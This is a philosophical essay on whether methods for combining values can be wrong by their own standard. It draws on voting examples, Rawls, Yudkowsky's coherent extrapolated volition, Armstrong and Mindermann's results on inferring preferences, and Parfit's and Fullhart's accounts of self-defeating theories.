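# Can a method for combining values be wrong by its own standard?

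## What it means for a method of combining values to fail by its own standard

An aggregation method is a rule that takes several values, preferences or moral views and returns one ranking or choice. Elections, juries and hiring committees use one, as do economists who add up gains and losses across a population and a person who weighs a better salary against living near her parents. The method's inputs are a description of people's values, such as a stack of ballots or a table of welfare scores. Its verdict is the ranking or choice it returns for a given case.

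To show that a method for combining values fails by its own standard, a critic has to use something its adopters already accept or a result the method itself produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method for combining two or more people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. Any such method therefore breaks at least one of the five, but that alone doesn't make it wrong by its own standard, because the people who adopted it may never have cared about that condition.

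Many methods also have a target, a result they are supposed to deliver that can be stated without naming the method. A jury's target is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A coin toss between two children who both want the front seat has no target, except perhaps a fair toss. Elections are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats every voting method as an attempt to reflect the "overall group opinion" as well as possible. This seems to be a target, but Borda and Condorcet had different ideas of what the group's opinion is, and it is hard to explain either idea without describing a way of counting.

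### What a method may combine

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate three jobs that all go by the name of aggregation.

Value aggregation combines several considerations into one evaluation. Baum and Slavkovik's running example is a platform that must decide whether to remove a post containing the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Removing the post has one factor in its favour (it respects norms that protect children) and one against (it suppresses a historical document). Leaving it up has two factors in its favour (the picture is historically important and in the public domain) and one against (the child's exposure). If the platform counts the favourable factors, leaving the post up wins two to one. If a single decisive factor settles each option's score instead, and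 those factors are the loss of history for removal and the child's exposure for leaving the post up, both options come out negative and tie, even though the factors themselves haven't changed. Baum and Slavkovik also treat adding up different people's welfare as value aggregation, although there the things added are all of the same sort.

Uncertainty aggregation deals with a person who doesn't know which moral view is right. In Baum and Slavkovik's version, the value of an option *a* is

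u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

where *v* is a moral view, *c* is a way the facts might be, and Pr is the probability that this view and these facts are the true ones. In words: take the value that each view gives the option, multiply it by how likely the view is, and add up. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident in a view on which eating meat is worth +1, and 30 per cent confident in a view on which it is worth −10, with abstaining worth 0 on both. Eating meat then scores 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, and she should abstain. A simpler rule, "follow the view you find most likely", tells her to eat it. The sum also assumes that the two views measure value on a common scale, which is a lot to assume.

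Choice aggregation functions take many people's rankings and return the option or options the group should choose. Baum and Slavkovik say that these functions have no standard definition beyond their form, and they single out one requirement as especially defensible: an option that everybody ranks first should be the only winner.

Their larger claim is that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision. They aim it at AI developers who hope to avoid moral theory by collecting people's preferences, but it also applies to a parish council. Somebody has to decide who counts, how to measure what they want and which rule to apply. If that is a moral decision, it can presumably be mistaken, but it is hard to say what would make it so.

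### One set of ballots, two winners

Suppose nine voters rank three candidates. Social choice theorists call the full list of ballots a profile.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, b, a |

Plurality rule, the most widely used voting method, elects the candidate ranked first by the most voters. With three candidates, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Candidate b, for example, gets 4 points from the first group, 6 from the second and 2 from the third.

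| Candidate | First places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 8 |
| b | 3 | 12 |
| c | 2 | 7 |

Plurality elects a and the Borda count elects b from the same ballots. They differ because plurality counts only each voter's first choice. Five of the nine voters ranked a last, which has no effect on a plurality count.

The Borda count elects b here, and b beats each rival one on one, by 5 to 4 against a and by 7 to 2 against c. But the Borda count doesn't always elect the candidate who wins every such contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B, and C would beat every other candidate head to head. Proponents of B and of C still disagree about who should win.

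Theorists constructed profiles like these to make the rules disagree, and the rules may disagree less often on real ballots. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Michael Regenwetter and his colleagues analysed data from a variety of elections and found that many of the supposedly irreconcilable methods agreed perfectly. That makes the choice of method less urgent in practice, but it doesn't settle what to think when the methods disagree.

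### Four ways to be wrong by one's own lights

The simplest complaint against a method comes from the people whose values it combined. For example, nine friends vote on where to have dinner, and the steakhouse wins with four votes, but the other five all ranked it last and refuse to treat it as the group's choice. The standard here is the voters' own values. A voter can dislike a result without rejecting it, and people on the losing side of a fair vote often accept the outcome. The complaint is stronger when some of the winners share it, as when a friend who voted for the steakhouse sees the ballots and agrees that the group should have gone elsewhere. In the encyclopedia's 21-voter profile, 13 voters rank the plurality winner last. The entry takes this to suggest that she should not be elected, well before it settles who should be.

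A method can also count against itself by selecting a different method when people use it to choose one. For example, the members of a housing cooperative that decides everything by simple majority might vote, by simple majority, to require two thirds from now on, even if no one had complained about any particular decision. Plurality would also select a different method on the nine-voter profile if its only rival were the Borda count, since five voters prefer Borda's winner. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko (2006) say that such a rule "rejects itself according to its own rationale". They assume that voters rank the rules purely by the outcomes each would produce. The cooperative's members may have had another reason, such as thinking that a narrow majority shouldn't be able to spend everyone's money.

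When a method has a target, another procedure may reach it more often. For example, a panel hearing a fraud case might consist of an accountant who judges such cases correctly 90 per cent of the time and two laypeople who each do so 60 per cent of the time, with all three making their mistakes independently. The majority would be right about 79 per cent of the time, while the accountant deciding alone would be right 90 per cent of the time. Majority voting would therefore be the worse method even if all three were content with it.

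This case is awkward because majority rule also has strong merits as a procedure, which hold whether or not the defendant is guilty. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, it is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to a change of vote in the right direction. But whether it meets its own standard of accuracy depends on the jurors. If all three were equally accurate, better than chance and independent of one another, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, majority rule would be the most reliable rule possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice.

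The last kind of failure is more like a clerical error, where the written procedure doesn't match its description. For example, a chess club's bylaws describe the chair as "the choice of the majority", but the instructions the secretary follows give the post to whoever gets the most votes. For years there are only two candidates, so nobody notices the difference. Then three people stand, the ballots look like the nine-voter profile, and a becomes chair with four votes out of nine, short of a majority.

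Social choice theorists have a neat way to put this. They define an aggregation rule as a mapping from profiles to decisions, so that two quite different sets of instructions count as the same rule if they return the same decision for every profile. The club's description and its instructions are different rules, because on this profile the description yields no winner at all. Correcting the instructions would do nothing to discredit majority rule. (Nor would a voter who filled in her ballot wrongly. A verdict can go astray because the inputs misdescribe what people value, and then the fault may not lie with the method.)

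### The puzzle

Suppose someone holds that what is best for a group just is whatever the Borda count elects, and the count then elects an outcome that everyone involved finds appalling. If she says that the outcome is still the best one, nothing seems able to show that the method is wrong. If she admits that the method has gone wrong, she must have judged the outcome by something else, which looks like the real standard, with the Borda count as an approximation to it.

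The four kinds of failure don't solve her problem. If the diners' rejection shows that the verdict was wrong, then their acceptance seems to be what matters. If a more accurate procedure would be better, what matters is the target it tries to reach. An error in the instructions isn't a fault in the method itself. The cooperative's vote looks more promising, since it uses no standard but the method's own verdict. But the vote shows a failure only if we assume that a method ought to choose itself, and it isn't obvious that this requirement can come from the method.

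The same difficulty arises in the debate over coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, presents CEV as the "literally optimal or ideal or normative" thing to do with such an AI, provided its builders can align it well enough. The article also identifies what is right, for a given speaker, with what that speaker would want after these improvements. That seems to leave no standard outside the method by which its result could be wrong.

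But the article also considers what to do if the calculation finds no agreement anywhere, not even on people's wish to stay alive. It says the programmers have probably picked a silly way to construe people's volition and should think again. It uses the ordinary idea of helping someone to tell silly construals from sensible ones. Giving a friend the orange juice they asked for isn't help if the juice is poisoned. A defender of CEV can reply that only a description of the method has failed, as with the chess club. That's a fair reply, but the chess club could check its instructions against a definition of "majority" that everyone already knew. The programmers would have to recognise a bad description of CEV without a finished one to compare it with, and whatever lets them do so looks a lot like a standard.

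Something can be evidence against a method for combining values without being the standard for judging it. Someone who finds bathwater scalding while the thermometer reads 20 degrees will conclude that the thermometer is broken, but nobody thinks that skin defines temperature. The water does have a temperature, though, so both the feeling and the reading can be inaccurate. Much of the dispute is about whether anything plays the same role as that temperature when people combine their values.

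There are five main views of how to judge a method. The first is that the method, correctly described, settles what is best, so only a mistake in writing it down or carrying it out can count against it. The second treats the method as a tool for reaching values that it doesn't define, so it can be worse than other methods at reaching them. The third is that a sound method must select itself when people use it to select a method. The fourth allows a method to start out wrong as long as it can correct itself, as CEV is meant to do by replacing its first version if necessary. The fifth is that people should adjust their methods and their judgements about particular verdicts to each other until the two fit, without treating either as final.

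## The view that there is nothing beyond the method for it to miss

When people toss a coin for the front seat, nobody wonders afterwards whether the result was correct. Someone who takes the same attitude to the Borda count insists that the best outcome for a group just is whatever wins the count, which looks stubborn when the winner is appalling. Defenders of the view think that more of ethics works like the coin toss than we usually suppose.

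### Bets, cakes and trials

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher Rawls (1999) separates procedures like this from others by asking whether we can say what the right result is before we start. For example, several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. She expects the others to take any larger pieces first, so she does best by cutting equally. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because we know beforehand what a fair division is, and the procedure is sure to produce it if the cutter has a steady hand and wants as much cake as she can get.

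A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has a prior standard, whether the defendant is guilty, but no set of legal rules leads to the right verdict every time. A court can follow all the rules carefully and still convict an innocent man through an unlucky combination of circumstances.

Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. Suppose three friends each bring £20 and spend the evening betting on coin tosses at even money. The bets are fair in his sense because everyone makes them voluntarily, nobody cheats and nobody can expect to gain, so a £5 bet is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 5 = 0 on average. At midnight one friend has £45, another £15 and the third nothing. That distribution is fair, or "at least not unfair", because it came out of fair bets, and the same would have been true of any other split of the £60. The loser can complain if the coin was loaded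 or somebody miscounted the winnings, but not that the bets failed to produce the right distribution, because no distribution was right independently of the bets.

Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income in a society similarly, at least within a certain range. He held that if the institutions are just and people have kept to the rules, the shares they end up with are also just. He thought there was no answer to whether, in the abstract, one way of dividing a stock of goods among people with known desires is better than another.

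Utilitarians disagree. Rawls groups their view of institutions with the trial, because they see a tax law as a more or less imperfect device for producing the greatest net balance of satisfaction. A utilitarian can discover that a tax law fails to maximise the sum of welfare, which plays the same role in her theory as the defendant's actual guilt does in a trial. But she has nothing further against which to check the sum itself.

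The gambling case is the view's clearest example, but its application is limited. The friends' bets make the result fair only because the starting conditions were fair, and the betting didn't supply the standard for judging those conditions. Rawls also insists that people must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so if the mere possibility were enough, a thief could defend his takings by pointing out that he might have won them. When a method relies on what people would want if they knew more, nobody has carried out the learning and thinking it describes, so its defenders need a different argument.

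### What an idealised self would want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes constructivists as holding that there are truths about what we ought to do, and that these are made true by what people would agree to under specified conditions. Rawls defended a version limited to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* quotes his 1980 lectures, in which he held that there are "no reasons of justice" apart from the procedure for constructing the principles of justice. People still can't construct whatever principles they like. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Constructivism* explains, political principles are products of thought, but people make them out of materials suited to political argument.

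Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out a related theory about what a single speaker means by "right". Suppose a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because she would have asked for it if she had looked. You have "extrapolated" her wishes by adding a fact. The theory extends this to arguments and self-knowledge. A man wants revenge on the Capulets, but a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation would change his mind. Another man campaigns against green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness, but he would stop if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them. On this theory, a person who asks what is right is asking what they would want after such corrections.

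Arbital compares rightness with the number of apples on a table. There are six apples because the function "count the apples on the table" gives six when applied to the table as it is, though nothing on the apples is marked "6". People can miscount and then correct themselves, and there would still be six apples if nobody were looking or if a pill made everyone see seven. Rightness is supposed to be the result of a much more complicated function, which starts from what people now value and takes in every argument that would properly change their minds.

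This theory preserves much of what people already believe about morality. Someone can think an act right and be mistaken. An uneven division of a pie can be unfair even if nobody eating it notices. A pill that made you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds wouldn't make it right, because "right", as you use it now, refers to the function that your present mind fixes. After taking the pill, you would be acting on a different function. So people can make moral errors, but the function's own result can't be wrong, because on this theory "right" has nothing else to refer to.

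Arbital rejects the alternative that rightness is an irreducible property, attached to acts like a tag, which our brains somehow detect. It objects that no such tags exist, that we couldn't perceive them if they did, and that we would have no obvious reason to care about them. It adds that nobody could make murder good by swapping the tags. This last objection is rather hasty, because most philosophers who believe in an irreducible rightness also think that you can't change whether an act is right without changing something else about the act or its circumstances.

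Some people ask why anyone should care about extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky replies that a human brain produced their opinion about what we should care about instead, and the extrapolation passes through human brains, including their moral arguments. If a chain of moral reasoning would persuade everyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would arrive at it. Any rival standard someone proposes is therefore another input to the extrapolation. The ability to take in such proposals is an advantage over a fixed list of moral principles. But the argument doesn't show that a consideration is correct *because* people would accept it. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can accept the whole argument and regard extrapolation as a good way of finding those facts.

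An old objection from the philosopher G. E. Moore also applies. If "good" just meant "what I would want after extrapolation", then asking whether what I would want after extrapolation is good should be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but it doesn't seem pointless. Arbital's answer is that two things can be identical without the identity being obvious, as heat turned out to be disordered kinetic energy. That explains how the question could be worth asking even if the two are identical. But physicists had experiments to show that they had identified heat with the right thing, while a defender of extrapolated volition has to rely largely on how well the theory fits what we already believe about right and wrong.

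The theory also covers less than CEV needs, since it defines "right" only for one person at one moment. If two people's idealised selves would still disagree, the theory doesn't make their combined verdict right for either of them. Arbital defends combining everyone's volitions on the grounds that it is about the "least jerky" thing the builders of a very powerful AI could do. That may well be true, but it is an appeal to fairness rather than to the meaning of "right".

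### Preferences that a model creates

Extrapolation needs something definite in a person to start from. A more radical argument, made in online discussions of how machines might learn human values, does not assume that such a starting point exists.

Nora says she wants to give up smoking, then buys cigarettes on her way home. A complete account of how her atoms move wouldn't include wanting to quit or wanting to smoke. Wants come in only when somebody describes her more coarsely, as a person with aims, and there is more than one way to do that. You could model her as wanting to quit but having a weak will, or as wanting to smoke and telling people what they like to hear. According to this argument, once you have chosen a model of Nora and a procedure for reading values off it, there are no further "actual preferences" hidden inside her for you to miss or to check the answer against. You can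 still do the job badly by modelling her in a way she wouldn't want.

As it stands, this argument would also show that no one can be wrong about lungs. A complete account of the atoms wouldn't mention lungs either, but a doctor can certainly be wrong about Nora's. The argument needs some reason to think that preferences differ from lungs in this respect.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, provide the best candidate. They describe a person in two parts. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a score, and represents what she wants. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, a complete specification of what she does in every situation, and represents how well or badly she pursues what she wants. If π is the policy she actually follows, then any pair for which

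p(R) = π

fits everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return π regardless.

Suppose Nora always chooses coffee over tea in the morning and does the reverse in the evening. Here are three descriptions of her, with the scores each gives to her options.

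| How Nora chooses | Coffee, morning | Tea, morning | Coffee, evening | Tea, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the drink with the lowest score | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Follows this routine whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person may like what she drinks, hate it and always choose what she hates, or not care. All three descriptions predict the same cups at the same times. Watching her for another year wouldn't show which is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows her whole policy.

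Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second Nora, though most people will find her absurd and expect it to. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Nora's behaviour determines her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three kinds of description in the table adds only a few instructions to the policy, so all three are about as simple as a fitting description can be. In one of them, Nora always chooses perfectly, so she wanted both to buy the cigarettes and to announce that she was quitting. And if we take any more sensible account of her and put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, we get an account of about the same length in which she wants the opposite.

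The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, since anyone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Nora is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the account we would find sensible is more complicated than the silly ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's preferences would have to include details like these.

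So something other than behaviour and simplicity has to rule out the possibility that Nora hates her coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, or they would never agree about when someone is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A finished account of what Nora wants would therefore also reflect whoever drew it up, including their culture and even how the question was put to them.

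That is a reason to think preferences are worse off than lungs, though not a conclusive one. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer, and Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition" that the observer can't pick out. An assumption that behaviour can't confirm may still be true. Someone who loves her morning coffee and someone who loathes it presumably also differ in the brain, and a scan might show the difference. Somebody would then have to decide which kind of brain activity counts as wanting. That would be another assumption of the same sort, but possibly an easier one to agree on.

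In practice, people add these assumptions by choosing a method. They can look at what someone does and assume she is being roughly sensible, or ask her and believe the answer. They can also look at feelings such as regret, surprise and joy, or define an explicit procedure, as CEV does. When Nora has a stone in her shoe, it hardly matters which method they use, because she takes the stone out, says it hurt, feels relieved, and wouldn't want it back even if she knew more.

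The methods give different answers about Nora's cigarettes. Her purchases suggest that she wants to smoke, her statements suggest that she wants to quit, and her feelings depend on whether you ask during the cigarette or at bedtime. If she were fully informed, she would probably quit, though she might prefer the cigarettes and a shorter life. The methods also fail in easier cases. In 1919 several Chicago White Sox players took money to lose the World Series, and a spectator who assumed that they were trying to win would have concluded that they were playing badly. Defendants say what helps them, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema. Most of us know to make allowances in cases like these, but nobody has written down a rule that covers them all.

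This divergence is unsurprising to someone who thinks that modelling creates preferences, because on that view the methods were never measuring the same thing. The White Sox are harder to explain, because the crooked players seem to have had an aim that the spectator missed. A defender of the view could reply that we have only replaced the spectator's model with a better one, which takes the bribes into account. We can accept that, but we still need to know what makes the new model better.

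### Why this procedure?

Yudkowsky saw early on that a procedure's name doesn't prove that it does what the name says. Someone could imagine a man called Fred replaced by a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call this process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic". Yudkowsky thinks Fred would object, and he doesn't base that judgment on the imagined leaves.

The designer of the leaf procedure could decide that westward means "carry on, this is what I want", and the procedure's own output would then count as Fred's approval of it. If any procedure could create the values it reports, this one would have created Fred's, and he would have nothing to complain about. A defender of the view has to exclude this procedure, and the natural reason is that the leaves have nothing to do with Fred. But then procedures can have more or less to do with Fred, and a poor one can miss what he values.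 Yudkowsky seems to accept this. Later in the paper he describes the difficulty of CEV as finding a procedure "such that our volition, as defined, is what we intuitively want", which allows the two to differ.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A similar problem arises for what you would want if you were fully informed and thinking clearly. Suppose you would then want to keep a promise to a dying friend. If you would want this because it is right, idealisation only helped you to see something that was already so. If it is right because you would want it, there must be some reason why that version of you has the authority, and not you after three nights without sleep. Anyone who answers that people judge better when they are informed and rested has to say what they are better at.

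Sometimes this is easy to answer. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wanted the diamond, so his own aim gives us a reason to correct his belief. But this case is like the criminal trial, because the diamond is in box B whatever an informed Fred would say, whereas the man who wants revenge on the Capulets has no such fact to check.

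A better reply is that people's own standards determine the conditions. Arbital's function includes the conditions under which we would endorse a change of mind, which allow a change caused by a good argument but not one caused by a pattern of rotating pixels that hacks the brain. On this reply, asking why we should use these conditions to find out what is right is a bit like asking why we should count apples to find out how many there are.

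If the procedure gets its authority from the standards people already have for changing their minds, then a written version that departs from those standards is wrong, even if a machine follows it exactly.

People who hold this view still reject some procedures quickly. Arbital dismisses the instruction to adopt whichever way of determining rightness would lead to the most paperclips, even though nobody can run the correct function or write it out. The apple example shows how this is possible. Someone who often miscounts and couldn't define a number still understands counting well enough to know that the number of apples on the table isn't the paperclip in your hand. In the same way, a person who rejects the paperclip procedure may be applying the correct function roughly, in her head, without consulting anything beyond it.

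Those who think that modelling creates preferences can reply instead that the rejection is one more attitude to put into the model. Suppose a procedure infers values entirely from purchases and concludes that Nora values cigarettes above her health. She objects to inferring values this way at all. If the procedure gives her objection no weight because it isn't a purchase, she is in the same position as Fred with his leaves. If her objection has to be able to change the procedure, then the procedure must meet a standard: Nora's own view of how others should describe her.

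The defender can add that somebody still has to interpret the objection. Perhaps Nora was only embarrassed. It seems right that we learn about people's attitudes only by some method. But we also learn the temperature of bathwater only by some method, and the temperature doesn't depend on how we measure it. The critic can't settle the matter either by pointing out that people experience their values as something to discover. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* argues that our brains model the world as though there were a fact of the matter about our values, and treats whether such a fact exists as a separate question.

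The murder pill is a harder case for this defender than for Arbital. A commenter on Arbital's article argued that if a pill makes killing seem good to you, what is right also changes, and an AI would be correct to recommend killing. It is hard to see how this defender could disagree, since she lets the current model of a person settle everything, and a model of you after the pill would fit your new behaviour well. She could give priority to your attitudes from before the pill, but she would need a reason to, and the new model wouldn't provide one.

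Arbital's comparison with counting avoids this and is the more convincing defence, but it protects less than it seems to. If people can reject a procedure because it fits badly with a function they grasp only roughly, then only the function can't be wrong, and nobody has written it down. Any method people could adopt, including any written version of CEV, is an attempt to state that function and can get it wrong.

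## The view that the method is a tool for reaching values it does not define

On this view, the Borda count, a sum of welfare scores and any written version of CEV are tools for reaching something else, such as what is good for people or what they really want. People who hold this view expect a method to fail sometimes, so they can easily explain an appalling verdict as one of those failures. The view also lets people accept a standard without using it to make their decisions, an option utilitarians have long had reason to consider.

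### A utilitarian who doesn't calculate

A standard of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a way of choosing what to do. By the standard of act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. It doesn't follow that anyone should add up welfare before acting.

Suppose Ruth is a utilitarian who will have 100 chances this year to keep or break a promise, with about as much at stake each time. Keeping the promise would do the most good in 95 of these cases. If she keeps every promise, she does the right thing 95 times. If she works out the consequences each time, she might spot all five exceptions but also talk herself into breaking 15 promises she should have kept, because she was tired or wanted an evening at home. She would then do the right thing only 85 times, and her friends might stop relying on her. So by her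 own standard she should keep her promises without calculating, even though total welfare is still what makes keeping them right.

Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that universal happiness was the ultimate standard but needn't always be "the end at which we consciously aim".

Groups can do the same. A council that accepts the utilitarian standard could ask all its residents how much they would gain from a new bus route and add up the answers, but those who wanted the bus would soon learn to exaggerate. An ordinary vote may produce more welfare in the long run, even though it doesn't measure welfare. If the vote picks a bad route, the council can say that voting failed this time without giving up its standard or voting.

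### Parfit's kinds of self-defeat

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined several ways people can frustrate a theory's aims by taking the theory seriously. By its aims he meant what people should achieve according to the theory.

A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well when they try to follow it. Parfit's main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person ought to do whatever makes her own life go best. Someone who always tries to do this will find it hard to have real friends, and friendship is part of what makes a life go well. Wikipedia's article *Derek Parfit* gives the example that it may be in my interest to become trustworthy, so that others will make agreements with me, even though I will sometimes do worse by keeping an agreement than by breaking it.

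Parfit denied that this refutes the self-interest theory. The theory doesn't require people to always think about their own interests. If a different character would make someone's life go better, then according to the theory she should acquire that character, so the theory doesn't fail in its own terms. Parfit accepted the odd consequence that the trustworthy person acts irrationally, according to the theory, when she keeps an agreement to her own disadvantage, even though it was rational for her to become someone who would keep it.

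The same defence works for consequentialist theories such as utilitarianism, according to which the right act is the one with the best results. Ruth's calculations went wrong because she was a poor judge of results, but a theory about which acts are right can be true even if people are bad at identifying them.

A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should stop believing it and believe something else. Preston-Roedder describes how this could happen to consequentialism. People who believe it may neglect their families, or harm someone because they wrongly think the harm is necessary for a greater good. If they would produce better results by believing in ordinary rules about loyalty and honesty, then by consequentialism's own standard they should come to believe in those rules instead, if they can. In an extreme case, nobody would still believe the theory.

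This does not refute the theory, because it concerns the effects of a belief and not its truth. A patient might recover faster if she overestimated her chances, but her estimate would still be wrong. A different objection is that correct moral principles must be ones people can acknowledge in public, as Rawls and the philosopher Kurt Baier thought. That requirement is especially plausible for a method that a whole group has to live under, but it adds something to the theory's own aims.

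Parfit took direct self-defeat more seriously. A theory is directly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well even when they succeed in following it, so bad judgement isn't to blame. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart 2023) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the police hold two bank robbers, Andy and Betty, in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each gets one year in prison, and if both inform, each gets seven. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets ten years. Each gets less time by informing, whatever the other does. But if both follow the self-interest theory perfectly, they each serve seven years when they could have served one.

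A single person can do this to himself over time. Fullhart discusses a left-wing Russian nobleman of 20 who knows that he will be right-wing by middle age and will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract committing $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he does what he most prefers at each age, he makes both donations and they cancel out, even though at both ages he would prefer making neither donation to making both.

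Parfit thought that direct self-defeat was a serious objection to common-sense morality but not to the self-interest theory, which is only about what an individual has reason to do. In his example, the fishermen of a poor village share a lake with few fish left. Common-sense morality requires parents to put their own children first, and each man's children will eat slightly better if he fishes without restraint, whatever the others do. But if they all do so, the stock collapses and all their children go hungry. Morality is supposed to cover how we should *all* act, and Parfit argued that common-sense morality does this badly for these parents, judged by their own aims. He proposed revising the requirement so that each man must limit his catch if enough of the others do.

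Majority voting can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose three flatmates hold a separate vote on each of three purchases and share the costs. The table shows each person's net gain or loss in pounds.

| Purchase | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | −30 | +10 | +10 |
| Parking space | +10 | −30 | +10 |
| Piano | +10 | +10 | −30 |
| All three | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Each purchase passes by two votes to one. Everyone understands the ballot and votes in their own interests, but everyone ends up £10 worse off than if the group had bought nothing.

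### Whether self-defeat counts against a theory

Fullhart thinks that philosophers are too quick to reject theories as self-defeating. He imagines people founding a commune. One member presents a plan, P, and argues that anyone who follows it will be doing the best he can, as an individual, for everybody's autonomy and flourishing. Another member points out that life will go badly if they all follow P, and that it would go much better, by the same measure, if they all followed her plan, P*. The first member readily agrees, since he had claimed only that *each* of them ought to follow P.

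Fullhart argues that the speaker hasn't contradicted himself, though the rest of the commune is unimpressed. When we ask what Andy should do, we treat Betty's choice as part of his circumstances and consider only whether he should inform or keep quiet. When we ask what the two of them should do, we compare pairs of choices. "Each should inform" and "they should both keep quiet rather than both inform" answer different questions, so both can be true.

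Andy still has to act, and Fullhart thinks the answer about Andy's own options should guide him. In another of Fullhart's cases, a dictatorship controls 100,000 citizens with bracelets that can shock them, and the bracelets stop working. If everyone takes theirs off and revolts, the regime will fall. If anyone loses their nerve, the revolt will fail and the state will torture and execute those who took part. The citizens can't confer. They would do best if they all removed their bracelets, but each can be nearly certain that somebody won't, so each should leave the bracelet on rather than join a revolt that would get people killed.

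The flatmates' votes also have different options, since each vote compares buying one thing with not buying it. Two of the three flatmates really do gain from each purchase. If they voted on whole shopping lists instead, majority rule couldn't settle on one. Buying only the dishwasher beats buying nothing by two votes to one. Buying the dishwasher and the parking space beats buying only the dishwasher by two to one, and buying all three things beats buying those two by the same margin. But buying nothing beats buying all three by three votes to none.

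Fullhart finds the same pattern in a puzzle about a man wearing a device that gives him electric shocks. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He always prefers to do so because the extra pain is so slight, but at setting 1,000 he would give back all the money to have the device turned off. Wherever he stops, he would prefer some other stopping point. Fullhart concludes that considering the whole series doesn't give the man coherent guidance either.

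I think this defence works better for Andy than for the commune.

The argument depends on people choosing separately, and Fullhart allows that the prisoners might reasonably treat joint silence as an option if they were choosing together. The commune's members and the flatmates are choosing together. Fullhart also grants that particular subjects may have requirements of their own, as Parfit believed morality does. A method for combining a group's values is supposed to tell the group what to do, so it is fair to object that everyone does worse by following it. The flatmates could add a final vote on whether to buy everything on the list or nothing, which would have saved them £10 each. But they would be changing the method because of what each of them wants, and the episode gives no reason to doubt that aim.

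Preston-Roedder defends an argument that does bear on targets. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that we would be better off if we had moral rights, for example against torture by the police, and that this is some reason to believe we have them. He meant that having the rights would itself be good, apart from any benefit of believing in them. Preston-Roedder argues that this reasoning, though it looks like wishful thinking, can be a legitimate objection to self-defeating theories.

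Preston-Roedder's version starts from the claim that any plausible moral theory gives us the aim of making the world better. If act consequentialism is true, it is wrong to marry the person you love, or take up the cello, whenever you could do more good some other way, so people have almost no freedom to shape their lives without doing wrong. If that freedom is valuable in itself, the truth of the theory makes the world worse in one respect, even if nobody believes it or acts on it. The theory therefore conflicts with an aim it gives us, and Preston-Roedder thinks we have some reason to reject it, unless removing the conflict would have comparable drawbacks.

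An obvious worry is that the argument would justify too many conclusions. It would be nice if there were an afterlife, but that is no evidence of one. Preston-Roedder replies that nature, unlike morality, doesn't aim to make things better. The same worry applies to pain, since it would be nice if pain weren't bad. He replies that a principle that flu is harmless wouldn't make the symptoms easier to bear. A principle about what we may do, by contrast, can change our situation in ways we already care about, such as how free we are to choose a career.

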